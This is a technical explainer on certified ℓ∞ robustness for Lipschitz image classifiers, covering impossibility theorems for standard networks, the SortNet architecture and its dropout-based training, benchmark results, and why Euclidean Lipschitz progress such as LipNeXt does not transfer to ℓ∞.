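No attack can be both fast and always optimal unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that two ℓ∞-distance layers can represent any Boolean function. A similar construction encodes 3-SAT. For pixels between 0 and 1, a first-layer neuron can represent a clause by computing the largest of values such as $x_1$, $1 - x_2$ and $x_3$. A second-layer neuron can then compute the negative of the smallest clause value, and negating its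 output gives the score. A uniform grey image scores 0.5. If any image in the ball of radius 0.5 around it scores higher, rounding that image's pixels to 0 or 1 satisfies every clause. Conversely, if the formula is satisfiable, some image in the ball scores 1. Finding the highest score in the ball is therefore NP-hard, even for two layers.

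## Networks that sort their inputs

An ℓ∞-distance network owes its small Lipschitz constant to an unusual neuron. A more obvious approach is to keep ordinary layers and limit their weights. In a standard ℓ∞ Lipschitz network, each layer computes

$$x^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W x^{(l-1)} + b\big), \qquad \sum_j |W_{ij}| \le 1 \ \text{ for every row } i,$$

where σ is a 1-Lipschitz function that acts on each value separately. Fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling all fit this description. No unit can change by more than the largest change among its inputs, so the network is 1-Lipschitz and the half-margin certificate applies.

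In practice, such networks certify only tiny ℓ∞ radii. Zhang and colleagues explained why in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* and, as a remedy, proposed a network that sorts its inputs. Their analysis uses order statistics. The $k$-th order statistic of a vector, $x_{(k)}$, is its $k$-th largest value. For (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), $x_{(1)}$ is 0.9, $x_{(2)}$ is 0.4 and $x_{(3)}$ is 0.2. Max pooling computes $x_{(1)}$ over a window, so a network that uses it is not standard in this sense.

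### Two impossibility theorems

A Boolean function takes $d$ bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. It is symmetric if the result depends only on how many bits are 1, as for AND, OR, majority and parity. Any two different bit vectors are at ℓ∞ distance 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is 1-Lipschitz, therefore certifies a radius of 0.5 at every input of any Boolean dataset.

Theorem 3.5 shows how far standard networks fall short. For every non-constant symmetric Boolean function of $d$ bits, there is a dataset labelled by that function on which no standard Lipschitz network has a certified radius above

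$$\frac{1}{2d}$$

at every input. The theorem holds for any depth, any width and any 1-Lipschitz σ. For 784 bits, the limit is 0.0006, about a sixth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. For AND and OR, a dataset of $d + 1$ inputs is enough to impose it.

Theorem 3.6 concerns approximation. Take any $d \ge 2$, any $k$ from 1 to $d$, and any standard Lipschitz network $f$ with one output. Some input $x$ with values between 0 and 1 then satisfies

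$$|f(x) - x_{(k)}| \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2d}.$$

A network that always outputs 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. With 784 inputs, the best standard network can reduce this worst-case error only to 0.4994. Zhang and colleagues show that both limits are tight, and even a linear function achieves 0.4994.

### The majority of three bits

The proof counts how much a network's output can change over a set of input pairs. For the majority of three bits, pair each vector that has two ones with each vector that has a single one and differs from it in one bit. There are six such pairs:

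| Bit that differs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| First | 110 and 010, 101 and 001 |
| Second | 110 and 100, 011 and 001 |
| Third | 101 and 100, 011 and 010 |

The majority changes in all six. Each bit changes in two of them, so the output of a neuron with weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ changes by a total of at most

$$2|w_1| + 2|w_2| + 2|w_3| \le 2.$$

This holds for every neuron in the first layer, so each input to the second layer also changes by at most 2. The same calculation applies to the second layer and every later one.

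The two scores of a classifier change by at most 4 in total over the six pairs, so in some pair they change by at most 2/3 in total. The inputs in that pair have different labels. If the network classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/3, because the difference between the two scores changes by the sum of the margins from one input to the other. One of the margins is then at most 1/3, so the half-margin certificate gives that input a radius of at most 1/6, which is $1/(2d)$ for $d = 3$.

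The obstacle is that a neuron's weights are fixed. The neuron must divide a total weight of 1 among three bits, but the majority function has to respond fully to whichever bit is decisive. Anil and colleagues had attributed the difficulty to the activation function. ReLU and other monotonic activations have slopes below 1 in places, which weakens the signal as it passes through the layers. The activation $|x|$ avoids this, but the counting argument still applies.

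The theorems limit what the half-margin rule can certify, which is not the same as how robust the classifier is. For inputs between 0 and 1, the OR of two bits has a standard network that computes

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\max(x_1, x_2)$$

as the score for "true" and 1/3 minus this value as the score for "false". At every bit vector the margin is 1/3 and the certified radius is 1/6, but the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5. In fact, one can shrink the weights of any ReLU network until it meets the row limits, and adjust the biases to match, without changing a single decision. Only the margins shrink. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a sharper method of bounding the Lipschitz constant than multiplying the layers' constants would probably escape their theorems.

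### A neuron that sorts

The second-largest of three bits, $x_{(2)}$, is their majority. It changes by 1 in each of the six pairs, for a total of 6. Using $x_{(2)}$ and $1 - x_{(2)}$ as the two scores gives a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 0.5 at every input. Sorting makes this possible because it applies each weight to a rank instead of a position, so the decisive bit always gets the full weight.

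SortNet builds sorting into every neuron. A neuron with input $x$ computes

$$y = w \cdot \mathrm{sort}\big(\sigma(x + b)\big), \qquad \|w\|_1 \le 1,$$

where sort lists the values from largest to smallest, $b$ contains a separate bias for each input, and σ is again 1-Lipschitz.

The proof that this neuron is 1-Lipschitz follows the computation from the inside out. Suppose no input changes by more than ε. Adding $b$ leaves the changes as they are, and σ cannot enlarge them, so no value that enters the sort changes by more than ε. Call these values $z$ before the change and $z'$ after it. At least $k$ of the values in $z$ are no smaller than $z_{(k)}$. After the change, these same $k$ values are no smaller than $z_{(k)} - \varepsilon$, so $z'_{(k)} \ge z_{(k)} - \varepsilon$. Exchanging the roles of $z$ and $z'$ gives $z_{(k)} \ge z'_{(k)} - \varepsilon$. Every order statistic therefore changes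 by at most ε, and

$$|y' - y| \le \sum_k |w_k|\,|z'_{(k)} - z_{(k)}| \le \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

As with ℓ∞-distance layers, the bound holds for every neuron in a layer and so for any number of layers.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron is the special case in which $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, $\sigma(x) = |x|$ and $b$ is the negative of the template. The neuron's own bias can move into the next layer.

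SortNet also includes GroupSort networks, an earlier design by Anil and colleagues that alternates affine layers with layers that sort values within small groups. When inputs are bounded, a full sort can reproduce these group sorts if biases first shift the groups into separate ranges. For example, if four values lie between 0 and 1, adding 2 to the first two ensures that a descending sort puts them ahead of the others. The result is the same as sorting each pair separately, except for the added 2, which later biases can remove.

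In practice, GroupSort networks use the MaxMin version, which takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and smaller of each pair. Each output depends on two weighted sums instead of one, so the total change in the counting argument can double at every sorting layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network needs more than $\log_2 d$ layers to approximate an order statistic of $d$ inputs, which is at least 11 layers for an MNIST image. Earlier experiments used no more than four layers. Two ℓ∞-distance layers can compute any order statistic exactly, though the paper's two-layer construction for the median has exponentially many neurons.

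A MaxMin network certified 79.0% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 but only 2.0% at ε = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network's lack of depth. The result fits their theory but does not confirm it, because nobody has shown that classifying digits requires order statistics of all 784 pixels, and deep MaxMin networks are also hard to train.

### Estimating the sorted sum with dropout

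Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights to a geometric series,

$$w_i = (1 - \rho)\,\rho^{\,i-1}, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1,$$

and using $\sigma(x) = |x|$, so that no value in the sort is negative. Training then keeps each value with probability $1 - \rho$, replaces the rest with zero, and takes the maximum. The $k$-th largest value is the maximum if the mask keeps it and drops the $k - 1$ values above it, which happens with probability $(1 - \rho)\rho^{k-1} = w_k$. The average over all masks is therefore exactly the weighted sum of the sorted values.

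For the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the sorted sum is 0.4 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.55. Under a random mask, the maximum is 0.8 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, 0.2 an eighth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 0.55.

The masks work like dropout, which switches off random inputs during training to reduce overfitting. They also make the gradients of ℓ∞-distance networks less sparse. Each mask still sends the gradient to a single input, but different masks select different inputs, so training can adjust more than one of a neuron's weights for the same image.

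The estimate is unbiased for one neuron with fixed inputs, but not for the whole network. With decreasing weights, $w \cdot \mathrm{sort}(z)$ is the largest value that any ordering of $z$ could give, so the neuron is convex. Random variation in the inputs of a convex function raises its average output. Certification avoids this problem by computing the sorted sums exactly.

SortNet includes all ℓ∞-distance networks as special cases, so a SortNet as a whole need not be convex, and finding the worst attack on it is NP-hard in general.

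### Accuracy and training cost

Zhang and colleagues tested fully connected networks of the same sizes as the earlier ℓ∞-distance networks. Some have a small conventional head, which the researchers certified with interval bounds. ImageNet64 contains ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The PGD attack took 100 steps.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | PGD | Certified | Seconds per epoch |
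|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Plain | 99.01% | 98.21% | 98.14% | 10.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Plain | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Plain | 65.96% | 57.03% | 56.67% | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With head | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Plain | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With head | 54.13% | 41.58% | 39.99% | 13.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | With head | 24.17% | 20.57% | 17.92% | 39 |
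| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Larger, with head | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% | 156 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | With head | 13.48% | 10.93% | 9.02% | 715 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Larger, with head | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% | 2,192 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the plain network's certified accuracy is 1.1 points below its accuracy under PGD, so the half-margin certificate again underestimates robust accuracy by very little.

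Zhang and colleagues describe their certified training as "free" because an epoch takes about as long as in ordinary training. The comparison is most favourable on ImageNet64, where CROWN-IBP needed 16,269 seconds per epoch and certified 8.73%. The smaller SortNet was 22 times as fast and certified slightly more. On CIFAR-10, a SortNet epoch took 14 seconds, while one version of CROWN-IBP took 87 and one version of plain interval training took 19. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs, and the 3,000 that Altstidl and colleagues later used for SortNet would take nearly 12 hours at 14 seconds each.

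SortNet improved on the ℓ∞-distance network at every radius tested, but the gains varied widely. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the version with a head had 2.8 points more certified accuracy and 7.1 points more clean accuracy. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy was only 0.33 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

ReLU networks have since overtaken SortNet on most of these benchmarks. The table compares SortNet's best certified accuracies with those of three kinds of interval-trained network from 2026. The TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 figures for CC-Dist come from De Palma.

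| Dataset and ε | SortNet | ReLU network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.53% (AD-CERT) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 94.00% (retuned IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 65.08% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.84% (AD-CERT) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 27.61% (CC-Dist) |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 9.54% | 14.12% (CC-Dist) |

SortNet is still much faster to certify. Certifying it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 8 seconds, whereas De Palma's verifier could take up to ten minutes on one image.

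### The record at 8/255

Altstidl and colleagues raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78% in 2023 by adding generated images to the training set. In every epoch, 70% of the training images came from the generative model. They also trained SortNet with and without dropout:

| SortNet at 8/255 | Epochs | Extra images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 3,000 | None | 53.38% | 39.72% |
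| With dropout | 3,000 | 10 million | 53.29% | 41.32% |
| Without dropout | 3,000 | None | 56.09% | 37.44% |
| Without dropout | 6,000 | None | 54.81% | 36.50% |
| Without dropout | 6,000 | 10 million | 54.75% | 41.78% |

Dropout helped when training used only the original images, but became unnecessary with ten million more. If this dropout was the random mask, then removing it set ρ to zero and each neuron used only its largest value, so the record-holding SortNet was effectively an ℓ∞-distance network. The other order statistics would then have helped on CIFAR-10 mostly by reducing overfitting, rather than by adding the expressive power that motivated the design.

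The extra data had a larger effect on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same number of training images. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

In February 2026, De Palma still described SortNet as the best-performing 1-Lipschitz architecture for ℓ∞ and wrote that Lipschitz-based methods are well known to be superior on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma also suggested training Lipschitz networks to imitate a robust teacher, a technique that had improved the clean accuracy of the ReLU networks.

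### Why Euclidean progress does not carry over

Lipschitz networks for Euclidean distance have improved much faster. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters. It certified 41.2% of ImageNet test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and, with separate training, 22.4% at a radius of 1.

A perturbation that changes each of $d$ values by ε has a Euclidean norm of $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, so converting these radii to ℓ∞ means dividing them by $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the converted certificates of two LipNeXt networks.

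| Euclidean radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | 256 million parameters | 512 million parameters, generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 0 | 85.0% | 92.7% |
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 | 1.30/255 | 58.8% | 68.6% |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 43.3% | 55.8% |

At a perturbation radius just under 2/255, the larger network certifies nearly as many images as SortNet and has far higher clean accuracy. At the full 2/255, AD-CERT certifies about nine percentage points more without generated images.

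An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of about 1.74, four times the largest in the table. The larger network loses about 13 points of certified accuracy for each additional 36/255. At that rate, none would be left beyond a radius of about 1.04. Training for larger radii might slow the decline, but the Euclidean requirement is also much stricter than the ℓ∞ one. A perturbation of Euclidean size 1.74 can turn a black pixel completely white, or change every value in a 10-by-10 patch by 0.1, more than three times 8/255. A proof for the Euclidean ball has to cover all these changes, although none of them is in the ℓ∞ ball.

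The difficulty in reusing the architecture and certifying it directly in ℓ∞ is keeping $L$ small. The half-margin certificate itself has almost the same form in Euclidean distance, where Brau and colleagues divide the margin by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ instead of $2L$.

LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length. Each row has a Euclidean norm of 1, but its ℓ1 norm is larger unless only one entry is non-zero, and can reach $\sqrt{n}$ for a row with $n$ entries. A layer of width 2,048 can therefore have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of about 45, and the product of the constants for two such layers can reach 2,048. The only orthogonal matrices that are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ reorder their inputs and may flip signs, so they cannot combine different inputs.

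Hu and colleagues found a similar restriction on convolution. They proved that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 and circular padding preserves Euclidean distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices, instead of using ordinary convolutions.

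The shifts would not raise the Lipschitz bound in ℓ∞ either, but the final pooling layer would. It takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions, which has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 8 for an 8-by-8 feature map, compared with 1 for mean or max pooling.

Sorting is also much easier to obtain in Euclidean distance. Rotating a pair $(a, b)$ by 45 degrees gives $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a - b)/\sqrt{2}$. Taking the absolute value of the second number and rotating back gives

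$$\frac{a + b + |a - b|}{2} = \max(a, b), \qquad \frac{a + b - |a - b|}{2} = \min(a, b).$$

Both rotations preserve Euclidean length, so a network with absolute values can sort pairs without weakening its certificate. LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of some of its channels. In ℓ∞, each row of the rotation has an ℓ1 norm of $\sqrt{2}$, which exceeds the row limit. Scaling both rotations down to meet the limit halves the maximum and the minimum, so the margin halves with every comparison.

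Larger ℓ∞ networks might still perform better, but testing this takes a lot of computation. Altstidl and colleagues enlarged only their Euclidean networks, because the ℓ∞ ones consist largely of fully connected layers, which need computation that grows with the square of their width. Zhang and colleagues left the design of a convolutional SortNet as an open problem.
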